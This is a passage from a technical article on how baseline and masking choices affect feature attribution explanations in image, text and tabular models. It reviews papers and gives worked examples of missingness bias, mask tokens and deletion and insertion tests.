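| Layer masking | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The last column compares the scores with the outline of the labelled object, where 1 is a perfect match. A closer match looks better to a person, but if a network recognises boats by the water around them, correct scores should match the outline poorly. The accuracy column is stronger evidence, because the hidden patches were the same for all three methods. With layer masking, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly when half the patches were hidden.

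### Correcting the outputs

Retraining and layer masking both assume that the bias has to be dealt with inside the network. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network alone and correct only its outputs. Their method, MCal, starts from the logits $z$, the raw class scores before the softmax, and applies an affine transformation:

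$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

For a model with $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix that rescales and mixes the class scores, and $b$ adds a constant to each. MCal fits $W$ and $b$ on pairs of a clean input and a masked version of it, so that the corrected output for the masked version predicts the class that the model chose for the clean one. The loss is cross-entropy, which is convex in $W$ and $b$, so gradient descent can't converge to a poor local minimum.

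With four classes, the method fits only 20 numbers, and the fits that Sridhar and colleagues timed took at most five seconds. With 1,000 classes, it fits about a million and can overfit. To limit this, they suggest penalising large values or restricting $W$ to rescaling each class score separately. They also recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias grows with the amount of masking.

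They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. If $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are the same. If a two-class model splits clean inputs evenly and masked inputs 74 to 26, the bias is about 0.12. A masked split of 57 to 43 gives 0.01.

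The tests used eight medical datasets. A vision transformer classified the images, the language model Llama 3.1 answered the exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, handled the tables. The values below are averages over masking rates from 0% to at least 90% of the features.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
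| Brain MRI scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue images (BreakHis) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
| Patient records (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
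| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart recordings (CTG) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0.003 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. Retraining has clearly lower bias than MCal on the brain scans and comes close to it on the patient records. Replacement makes the bias worse on five datasets, but for images it meant filling the masked parts with the average colour instead of black, so the table does not test inpainting.

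MCal had an advantage in the comparison with retraining because it used a separate correction for each masking rate, while a single retrained model had to handle all of them. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted a single correction for all rates, it usually did worse than retraining.

The architecture column is surprising given Jain and colleagues' results. For images, it refers to a vision transformer that excludes the hidden patches from its calculations, yet the bias is only slightly lower than with black patches on two datasets and higher on the brain scans. The measure may be part of the reason. If a mask covers the tumour, "no tumour" is a sensible prediction, but the formula counts the shift toward that class as bias, and ImageNet has no equivalent class. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift toward "healthy" persisted when they left the central patches unmasked, where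 tumours are most likely, so lost information does not explain all of it.

The formula also uses only totals, so the measured bias would be zero if masking turned half the tumour predictions into healthy ones and an equal number of healthy predictions into tumour ones. MCal also improved accuracy on masked inputs without reducing it on clean ones, which is reassuring given this limitation.

Evidence that MCal improves the explanations themselves is weaker. On the brain scans, when only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest were visible, the corrected model stayed closer to its original confidence than the uncorrected model did. But MCal is trained to reproduce the original prediction on masked images, so this would tend to happen even if the patches were ranked no better.

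### Which model the explanation describes

Retraining produces a different model. A network trained with half of every picture missing has to recognise dogs whose heads are hidden, so it may learn to use paws or a lead that the original network ignored. Jain and colleagues caution that findings about the retrained model might not hold for the original.

One of their results suggests that explanations don't transfer fully between models. They hid the patches that different LIME explanations ranked highest and counted how many of ViT-S's predictions changed. Hiding the patches chosen by the model's own explanation changed the most predictions. An explanation from a second ViT-S, trained identically except for the random seed, came next, and one from ResNet-50 did little better than chance. If two models with the same architecture and training data need different explanations, a model with different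 training data probably does too. An organisation can avoid this problem by deploying the retrained model, so that the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions.

Dropping tokens and layer masking don't change the trained weights, and when nothing is masked, the output is identical to the original. They only define how the network should handle an incomplete image, which its training did not specify.

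MCal also keeps the weights, and in its simplest form the corrected explanation is a recombination of original ones. Suppose one $W$ and $b$ apply to every input, and write $\phi_i^{(c)}$ for the Shapley value of feature $i$ when the output is the original model's raw score for class $c$. The corrected Shapley value for class $t$ is then

$$\tilde\phi_i^{(t)} = \sum_c W_{tc}\,\phi_i^{(c)}.$$

The constant $b$ cancels because Shapley values depend only on differences between outputs. Suppose one patch of a scan adds 2 to the tumour score and subtracts 1 from the healthy score, while another adds 1 to the tumour score and subtracts 4 from the healthy score. If the corrected tumour score is the original minus half the healthy score, the patches' Shapley values for the tumour class become 2.5 and 3. The correction reverses their order, but only by counting evidence against "healthy" that was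 already in the original model.

This no longer holds exactly if the explanation uses probabilities, because the softmax is not linear. It also fails with a separate $W$ for each masking rate, as Sridhar and colleagues recommend, because the mixture then changes with the number of hidden patches. The output can jump when one more patch is hidden, just because a different correction applies. An analyst who uses MCal this way should publish the uncorrected scores next to the corrected ones, so readers can see how much of the explanation comes from the correction.

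## Masking words in text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers, for each token and computes its output from the embeddings and their order.

Ordinary words all mean something, so none of them can simply stand for a missing word. The vocabulary also contains special tokens, such as a marker for the end of a document, or padding, which brings short texts up to the length of longer ones so that a model can process them together. Attribution methods often borrow one of these special tokens as the baseline. Each way of hiding a word changes more than its meaning:

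| Way of hiding the word | Length and positions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Later words move forward | The rest may be ungrammatical, or mean something new |
| Mask token | Unchanged | Shows that a word is missing, if the model has learned what a mask is |
| Unknown-word token | Unchanged | Suggests a word or symbol outside the vocabulary |
| Padding token | Unchanged | Puts a filler in the middle of a sentence, where it does not normally occur |
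| Zero embedding | Unchanged | Gives the model a list of numbers that belongs to no word |
| Plausible substitute | Can change slightly | Usually keeps the grammar, but adds a new meaning |

Masking a word keeps the text the same length only if each of the word's tokens gets its own replacement token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives the example of "Elements", which is one token in Qwen3-8B and two in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, using two replacement tokens would reveal that the hidden word had two tokens, while using one would shorten the text.

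Software normally excludes padding from attention, the step in which the model passes information between tokens. If an attribution method replaces a word with padding and leaves the padding visible to attention, the model has to process an embedding that it may hardly have used in training. The method can avoid this by excluding the hidden token from attention and keeping the other tokens' positions unchanged, much like dropping a patch from an image.

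### One word hidden in three ways

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review is "The film was not good". The score of "not" is the model's output for the full review minus its output with "not" hidden. The outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Input | Output | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.10 | |
| Deletion: The film was good | 0.92 | −0.82 |
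| Mask token: The film was ___ good | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Average over plausible substitutes | 0.74 | −0.64 |

Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" reverses the review's meaning, so comparing the model's outputs for the two versions helps show whether it handles negation. This works because the remaining words form a sentence. Deleting "film" would leave "The was not good", and any change in the output might come from the broken grammar.

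When the mask token replaces a word in a review, attribution compares the model's output on the original with its output on a copy in which that word is unknown. That word could be "very" or "not", and a model that treats the token as a missing word should allow for both.

A substitute shows what the model would predict if the reviewer had used a different word. Suppose "very", "quite" and "not" fit the gap with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model outputs 0.96, 0.80 and 0.10 for them, which gives a weighted average of 0.74. This is conditional fill-in applied to words, so a word that the rest of the text implies scores close to zero. In "once upon a time", for example, almost every substitute for "time" would be "time" again, so the average output would barely differ from the original.

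The choice between deletion and the mask token also changes interaction effects. Suppose the output is 0.10 for the full text. With either method, it is 0.30 when only "good" is hidden and 0.50 when both "not" and "good" are hidden. When only "not" is hidden, it is 0.92 with deletion and 0.60 with the mask token. The interaction between the two words is then $0.10 - 0.30 - 0.92 + 0.50 = -0.62$ with deletion and $0.10 - 0.30 - 0.60 + 0.50 = -0.30$ with the mask token, about half as strong.

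### Whether a mask means "no information"

Researchers disagree about whether a mask token can represent a missing word in an ordinary language model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* studies how interaction effects change with the formatting of a prompt. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, study how these effects change when a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Both papers come from the same group at Tongji University and justify their masking in the same words. They argue that zero and average baselines can add misleading signals, while a dedicated mask token removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

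In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a language model has a suitable baseline for masked words depends on how it was trained. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model. In training, a fraction of the tokens, anywhere from 0 to 1, is replaced with a mask, and the model learns to recover the originals. It therefore learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Ordinary (autoregressive) language models learn only to predict the next token from the complete text before it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that these models have no trained baseline, and that zero embeddings and padding are out-of-distribution inputs for them.

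In the film review example, a model that had learned perfectly from masked reviews would output 0.74 for the review with a blank, which is the average over the words that could fill it. A model trained only on complete text has not learned what to output for a blank, so its output could be 0.60 or anything else. A trained mask therefore amounts to conditional fill-in without sampling substitutes, and it has the same drawback for words implied by their neighbours.

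Steerling-8B's training also suits Shapley values. It draws a separate masking rate for each block of text, uniformly between 0 and 1, so the number of masked tokens in a block is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The Shapley formula likewise gives equal total weight to every number of visible features. Within a block, the model was therefore trained on lightly and heavily masked inputs in about the proportions the formula uses.

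Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with the mask's embedding as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word are states the model was trained on, though Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path that way. In training, each position holds either a mask or a word, never a blend of their embeddings. When all the words move along the path together, the total attribution depends only on the ends, but how it is divided among the words depends on the blends. Replacing whole tokens with the mask avoids this problem.

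Their solution is also hard to apply to an existing model. They credit work from 2024 with adding masks during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, but expect this to give weaker guarantees than using masks from the start. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Someone who has to explain a decision made by Llama or Qwen cannot switch to Steerling-8B, because the explanation would describe a different model.

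### The tokens that served as masks

The 50 models in the prompt-formatting study have no common mask token. The procedure was to use a model's unknown-word token if it had a suitable one, and otherwise its padding token. Many models use another special token for padding, so the stand-ins varied widely:

| Models | Stand-in for a hidden word |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, the first Llama-MoE, Mistral, Mixtral, InternLM2 | Unknown-word token |
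| Llama-3 | A reserved token, used as padding |
| Llama-MoE-v2 | End-of-turn marker |
| Qwen2-7B, base version | Padding token |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Padding token for images |
| The other 20 Qwen models | End-of-text marker |
| First-generation OLMo, OLMoE | Padding token |
| OLMo-2 | End-of-text marker |

None of these is a mask that the model learned to fill in, so Madsen and colleagues' objection applies to all of them. An end-of-text marker replaced each hidden word for 24 of the 50 models, including the four OLMo-2 models.

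Replacing a word with this marker may also partly hide the words before it, because in training the text after the marker usually belongs to a different document. If the marker replaces "not" in "The film was not good", the model may treat "good" as the start of a new text and ignore "The film was". This effect would appear in the formula as an interaction between "not" and the words before it.

The study confirms that its interaction effects reproduce the model's outputs on all masked inputs. But the inclusion–exclusion formula guarantees this for any stand-in, even a bad one, so the match is not evidence that the token represents absence.

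Using different stand-ins for masked words also makes models harder to compare. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* scores sensitivity from 0 to 2, where 0 means that reformatting the prompt leaves the interaction effects unchanged. It reports that larger models are less sensitive. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the score falls with every increase in size except from 4B to 8B, where it rises from 1.484 to 1.499. The stand-in also changes between these two models, from the end-of-text marker to the image-padding token. It changes the same way between their base versions, whose score falls from 1.575 to 1.555, so the token may not be responsible for the rise. But because size and stand-in change together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

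Wang and colleagues compare a small model before and after it learns from a larger one. They mask up to 13 words of an instruction, giving up to 8,192 masked inputs, and find that training pushes most interaction effects toward zero. All their models, from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, predict the next word. Some of the apparent simplification may arise because training changes how the model reacts to the baseline value that replaces masked words. Repeating the comparison with another baseline value would help test this.

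### Zeros compared with padding

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) directly compares two stand-ins for masked words. The paper's own attribution methods need no baseline, because they measure how strongly a tiny change to each token's embedding affects the prediction. Semantic Scope measures the effect on the score of one particular next word, Fisher Scope on the probabilities of all possible next words, and Temperature Scope on the model's confidence.

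A baseline is used only to test the results. Each test hides the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, and combines the drops in the log-probability of the correct next word into one number. A larger drop means that the method found tokens the prediction depended on. The main test replaces the tokens' embeddings with zeros. A second version uses the embedding of a padding token and leaves it visible to the model, so that length and positions stay the same.

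They ran both versions on six models, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. One dataset contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage, and the other contains German sentences with English translations. The table gives the size of the drop for three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

| Ranking method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories: zeros | Padding | Gemma-3 1B, stories: zeros | Padding | Gemma-3 4B, translation: zeros | Padding |
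|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.19 | 1.36 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

With padding, one of the Scopes has or ties for the largest drop in all twelve combinations. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, the Scopes also keep the same rank relative to the older methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that their main result does not depend on what replaces the masked words.

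The Gemma results are much less stable. For Gemma-3 4B on translation, Integrated Gradients is the best of the five methods with zeros but ties for last with padding. Temperature Scope moves from last to first. For Gemma-3 1B on the stories, Integrated Gradients is far behind the others with zeros, but with padding all five methods are within 0.01 of each other, so that test can no longer be used to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one.

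On Gemma-3 4B, Integrated Gradients has an advantage when the test replaces masked words with zeros, but not when it replaces them with padding. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method may do well on this model because of how the model combines short-range and long-range attention. Since the model is the same in both tests, the choice of replacement is at least part of the explanation. Integrated Gradients used a zero baseline throughout, which matches the zero test but not the padding test. This match cannot fully explain the advantage either, because Integrated Gradients did not win on the other models when the test used zeros.

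The random rows are the most useful for the dispute about masks. Hiding tokens at random removes the same amount of information on average, whichever stand-in replaces them. If zeros and padding did nothing except remove that information, the drops should be about equal. For Qwen2.5 3B, however, the drop on the stories is 0.29 with zeros and 0.54 with padding, and the drop on translation is 0.20 with zeros and 0.45 with padding. At least one of the stand-ins must be affecting the prediction in some other way. Qwen's padding token in this test is the end-of-text marker that replaced hidden words in most of the Qwen models in the prompt-formatting study.

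The test suggests that replacing a word with a special token does not simply remove its meaning. The missingness bias that Llama 3.1 showed on masked exam questions, described in the previous section, suggests the same. The test does not show whether zeros or padding is closer to true absence.

### Start and end tokens

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because these can act as attention sinks, which draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. If one of them replaces a word in the middle of a sentence, it may draw attention away from the visible words. The prediction would then change even if the hidden word did not matter.

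They could not avoid such tokens completely, because Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text. This may be one reason padding lowers Qwen's predictions so much more than zeros do, but the experiment does not separate this effect from other possible causes.

Zero embeddings also have this problem. Liu and colleagues report that attention sinks distort Integrated Gradients near the start of its path, where all the embeddings are close to zero. They consider this a likely reason for the method's weaker results.

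### Dividing credit between words and images

A stand-in can also affect how much credit goes to text as a whole. Vision-language models process image patches and words as a single sequence of tokens. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found that existing attribution methods often rank punctuation and answer letters above the part of the image that the question is about. To correct this, they measure how much the log-probability of the model's response drops when padding embeddings replace all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or both. Writing these drops as $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, they calculate a Shapley value for the image:

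$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T).$$

The value for the text has $D_I$ and $D_T$ swapped. They then rescale the scores of the image patches so that the total image and text scores are in the same ratio as these two values.

For example, drops of 2 for the image, 6 for the text and 7 for both give Shapley values of 1.5 and 5.5. If padding in the image positions disrupts the model and adds 2 to each drop that involves the image, the image's value rises to 3.5 while the text's stays at 5.5. The rescaling would then multiply the score of every image patch by a further 2.3, although the model relies on the image no more than before.

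## Testing how far an explanation depends on its baseline

In the last example, padding in the image positions more than doubled the image's Shapley value, although the model relied on the image no more than before. Nobody could detect this from the final scores alone. Recomputing the scores with other baselines can expose it if the analyst knows which changes to expect.

### Recomputing with other baselines

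The check has four steps:

1. State the question as a comparison, such as why the lender refused this applicant when it approved others.
2. List the baselines that fit the comparison.
3. Recompute the attributions with each of them, keeping the model, its output, the features and the method the same.
4. Compare the signs, the rankings, the top few features and the totals.

The list should come before any scores, because otherwise an analyst can keep trying baselines until one gives a welcome answer.

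Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score of $10L + 0.5U - Y$, where $L$ is the number of late payments, $U$ is the percentage of available credit in use, and $Y$ is the length of the credit history in years. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 35. An applicant with 2 late payments, 60% of credit in use, and 3 years of history scores 47.

| Baseline $(L, U, Y)$ | Baseline risk | Late payments | Credit in use | Credit history | Total |
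|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved applicant (0, 30, 10) | 5 | 20 | 15 | 7 | 42 |
| Borderline approved applicant (1, 50, 4) | 31 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 20 | 30 | −3 | 47 |

The two approved applicants are both suitable baselines for the question, and they give attributions with the same signs and ranking. The attribution totals differ by 26, as completeness requires, because the two baseline predictions differ by that amount. The all-zero baseline describes someone who has never borrowed, so it isn't suitable for this question. With it, credit in use moves above late payments in the ranking, and the applicant's short history appears to lower the risk.

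Kendall's tau and the Jaccard index help to summarise the comparison when there are more features. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. The Jaccard index is the number of features that two lists of top features share, divided by the number that appear in either list. Between the first and last rows of the table, tau is 0.33 because one of the three pairs changes order. The Jaccard index is 0 for the top feature alone and 1 for the top two.

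Sampling can also change the scores, so it makes sense to first rerun the same baseline with a different random seed. Sarpong and Commey propose a similar order of checks for two methods that disagree: confirm that both explain the same output and use the same features, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

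### A different comparison or an unreliable model

Changing the baseline changes the comparison, and it can also change how the model behaves on the masked inputs. Sarpong and Commey regard baseline dependence as a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline or when they present the scores as the only correct ones. That standard is reasonable when the scores differ because the comparison has changed, but it is too lenient when they differ because the model is reacting to the masks. If a model predicts "crossword puzzle" because black patches cover the image, disclosing that the patches were black doesn't make the prediction any more informative.

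Higgs and colleagues give an example in which the comparison changes, using the Lorenz-63 system, whose states trace out two lobes. They first explained a network's predictions relative to the system's average state, and then relative to a single state at the far left edge of the left lobe. The maps of important variables changed considerably, and Higgs and colleagues warn that a variable may look important just because its value is far from the chosen baseline. They don't consider either baseline better. Even here, the model may contribute to the change, because a straight line between two states can pass through states that the system never visits.

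The clearest way to tell whether an explanation changed because of the comparison or because of the model's reaction to the stand-in is to change only the stand-in. Black and yellow patches both represent a missing part of a photograph, so when LIME's explanations for ResNet-50 hardly agreed across mask colours, the model's reaction to the masks was probably the cause. The tests with zeros and padding in text work the same way.

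For text, *ICE* (2026) recommends checking explanations with several ways of hiding words, because with only one, damage from the method can be mistaken for the importance of the words. It found that mask tokens produced degenerate outputs in models that predict the next word, so it instead deletes words or replaces them with words from other examples, excluding replacements that would give away the answer. These two methods do different damage, so a result that holds for both is less likely to be caused by the damage from either one.

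Another check is to retrain the model with a different random seed. If the two versions agree on real inputs but not on masked ones, the training data did not determine the outputs that the attributions depend on. The disagreement can be large. In the earlier example with two features that are always equal, the formulas $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ agree on every real row, but at the masked input $(1,0)$ they return 1, 0, 0 and 3.

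A control with random masks takes less compute because it needs no second model. If hiding randomly chosen features changes the output about as much as hiding the top-ranked ones, the masking itself may cause much of the change. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added this control to a comparison of popular image methods, using both zeros and noise as baselines. It concluded that unfamiliar inputs and lost information both contribute to the fall in the output.

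### When the baseline makes little difference

Some explanations hardly depend on the baseline. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to distinguish 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people using EEG recordings from 19 electrodes. They ranked the electrodes with Integrated Gradients under two kinds of baseline and compared the rankings in each of five rounds of training and testing. Kendall's tau between the two rankings stayed high, and the top one, three and five electrodes remained fairly stable.

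The paper describes its second baseline inconsistently. The methods section compares a zero signal with random noise that has the mean and variance of the training data, but the results section compares zero with baselines specific to each person.

We should expect some of this stability if the second baseline was noise. Šarčević and Frid had standardised each electrode's signal, so its mean was zero, and noise with the same mean would also be centred on zero. In a linear model, the two baselines would give the same scores on average. The rankings also came from absolute scores averaged over time, people and rounds, which hides changes of sign and differences between individual explanations. The result is reassuring about which electrodes matter overall, but it doesn't show whether the explanation of one patient's recording depends on the baseline.

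### Deletion and insertion tests

Stable scores can still be wrong, so researchers also test whether the highest-scoring features affect the model's output. A deletion test masks the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step. The better the ranking, the faster the output falls. An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. Each test's score is the area under its output curve, and lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion. Researchers often use these tests to choose a baseline for the attributions, but the tests also need a baseline to replace the masked features. We call this second baseline the fill.

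In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six baselines on five tabular datasets covering card fraud, crime rates, spam, reoffending and motion sensors like those in phones. They ranked features with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and two SHAP methods, replaced the top-ranked features with random noise, and measured the drop in the F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives.

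No baseline was best in every case. A constant, a blurred copy of the row, noise around the real values and an average over training rows were all competitive. Uniform noise and the most distant input often did no better than a random ranking of the features. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the data, and that uniform noise and distant inputs produce values unlike those in the data.

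Uniform noise did much better on photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explained 1,000 correctly classified images using Integrated Gradients with several baselines, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either an average value or blurred pixels. Uniform noise and training images were among the best baselines in both versions of the test. The blurred baseline did about as well as they did when the test also blurred the pixels, which suggests that a test may favour a baseline that resembles the replacement pixels. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would gain a similar advantage if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

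Single pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, so the article also tested covering a whole box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, probably because photographers put the object in the middle, where the centre of mass of a random map also falls.

A more recent test on ImageNet shows how much the baseline can affect a comparison between methods. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on 500 photographs with a ResNet18 network. Two of the methods replace the straight line of standard Integrated Gradients with another path. The guided version changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and the spectral version, which Kim and colleagues introduced, adds the coarse structure of the picture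 before the fine detail. Each method's score is its insertion score minus its deletion score, and higher is better.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching from a zero to a blurred baseline nearly doubles the score of Integrated Gradients. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that their spectral method is more robust, which is fair, since its scores vary by only 0.03 across baselines. But their main experiments use a zero baseline for all three methods, which is the worst choice for Integrated Gradients and the best for the spectral method. The spectral method's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.19 with the zero baseline to 0.01 with the blurred one, and the guided method comes first with the mean baseline.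 A comparison that uses only one baseline can therefore mostly reflect how well that baseline suits each method.

### Why the fill helps decide the winner

A linear model shows exactly how a deletion test favours some rankings. Let $c_i$ be the amount by which masking feature $i$ lowers the output. In a linear model this amount is the same whatever else the test has masked. With $d$ features, the test has $d$ steps. The feature ranked first stays masked for all of them, the next for $d-1$ of them, and the last for only one. If $c_{(k)}$ is the drop caused by the feature ranked in position $k$, then the outputs add up to

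$$\text{deletion score} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,c_{(k)}.$$

The score is lowest when the largest drops get the largest multipliers, so the best order runs from the largest $c_i$ to the smallest. The same order is best for an insertion test. We still need to work out $c_i$ for each fill.

In a linear model, setting feature $i$ to a value $b_i$ lowers the output by $c_i = w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same attribution with the baseline $b$, so their attributions always score best when the test's fill matches their baseline. With a fill of zero, the best-scoring order ranks features by $w_i x_i$, as gradient × input does.

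If the test instead adds random noise with an average of $m$ to the feature, the feature's real value drops out:

$$c_i = w_i x_i - w_i(x_i + m) = -m\,w_i.$$

Only the weights matter now, so a ranking by the plain gradient can win and $w_i x_i$ is no longer the right guide.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) derive this contrast between zeros and noise, but get the order for noise wrong. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature by 0.5 on average. They conclude that the largest weights should come first, but the formula gives the reverse. Adding 0.5 to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output, and a lower output scores better in a deletion test. The largest weights come first only if the noise lowers the features on average. If the noise averages zero, all orders score the same.

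For example, take the model $4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at the input $(1,3,5)$, where the output is 15.

| What the test does to a masked feature | Drops for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Winning order |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 4, 6, 5 | $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1$ |
| Sets it to 2 | −4, 2, 3 | $x_3$, $x_2$, $x_1$ |
| Lowers it by 0.5 on average | 2, 1, 0.5 | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
| Raises it by 0.5 on average | −2, −1, −0.5 | $x_3$, $x_2$, $x_1$ |

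When masked features are set to zero, ranking by $w_i x_i$ gives outputs of 9, 4 and 0, for a score of 13, while ranking by weight gives 11, 5 and 0, for a score of 16. Lower scores are better, so ranking by $w_i x_i$ has the better score. With the same model and input, but with noise that lowers the features, ranking by weight has the better score, 36.5 compared with 39.

Replacing a feature with noise is different from adding noise to it. In a linear model, replacing it works like filling in a constant, such as the mid-grey baseline for images, so the attribution still depends on the feature's real value.

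Some methods have an advantage in particular tests. Value Zeroing, a method for language models, scores a word by setting an internal representation of it to zero and measuring the effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this method should in theory set the upper limit in deletion and insertion tests that measure change in predicted probability, because it already measures the effect of zeroing. Counting how often the predicted class changes instead weakens this advantage, because a large change in probability may not change the class.

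### Eleven fills for the same photographs

Real networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues also tested how much the fill matters in practice. They explained ResNet50's predictions for more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs with over 15 attribution methods, then ran the deletion test with 11 fills. These included constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the picture with either the strength or the position of its component wave patterns scrambled.

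The methods' deletion rankings changed greatly with the fill value, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a value that suits it. The insertion rankings were much steadier, which might seem a good reason to prefer insertion.

To find out why the rankings stayed steady across fills, Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each masked image was to the network, using the distance between the network's internal response to it and the closest response to a training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of the fill, so the methods that score best are those that reach familiar images in a few steps. The rankings can therefore agree across fills even if they don't reflect which pixels the network uses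 in the photograph.

For a vision transformer, insertion depended more on the fill than it did for ResNet50, and deletion was unreliable for both.

The fills that lowered the network's class scores most also tended to produce the least familiar images. For most of the fills tested, ResNet50 still confidently predicted a class when the fill covered the whole image, so these images were far from empty for the network.

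Inpainting did not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. The generative model paints snow back in when the test masks the snow, and adds even more snow when the test masks the dog. In another example, a mask of scattered pixels and a mask of a structured region produced inpainted pictures with much the same content and the same deletion score.

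### An image that the network treats as empty

Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill for each network, an image to which the layer just before the output gives no response at all. Let $h$ be the part of the network up to that layer. They keep the average strength $r$ of each wave pattern in the dataset and adjust only the positions $\varphi$ of the patterns:

$$\min_{\varphi}\;\bigl\|h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\|^2.$$

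Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the patterns back into a picture. If the minimum is zero, the class scores come only from the constants in the final layer. The resulting images look very different across networks. This baseline is chosen to produce no response, whereas the learned baselines described earlier are chosen to produce few interactions.

In their measurements, it removed more information than the ordinary fills did at the same degree of unfamiliarity. This follows partly from the design, because both measures depend on the network's response to the image, and an image that produces almost no response can be no further from the training data than the size of the weakest response to a training image. The optimisation may also fail to find the best image. An image that produces no response as a whole can still produce one when a test pastes part of it into another picture, for example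 next to a dog's ear.

Even a clearly better fill would not show which attribution method is right, because each fill still has its own winning order.

### Subtracting one test from the other

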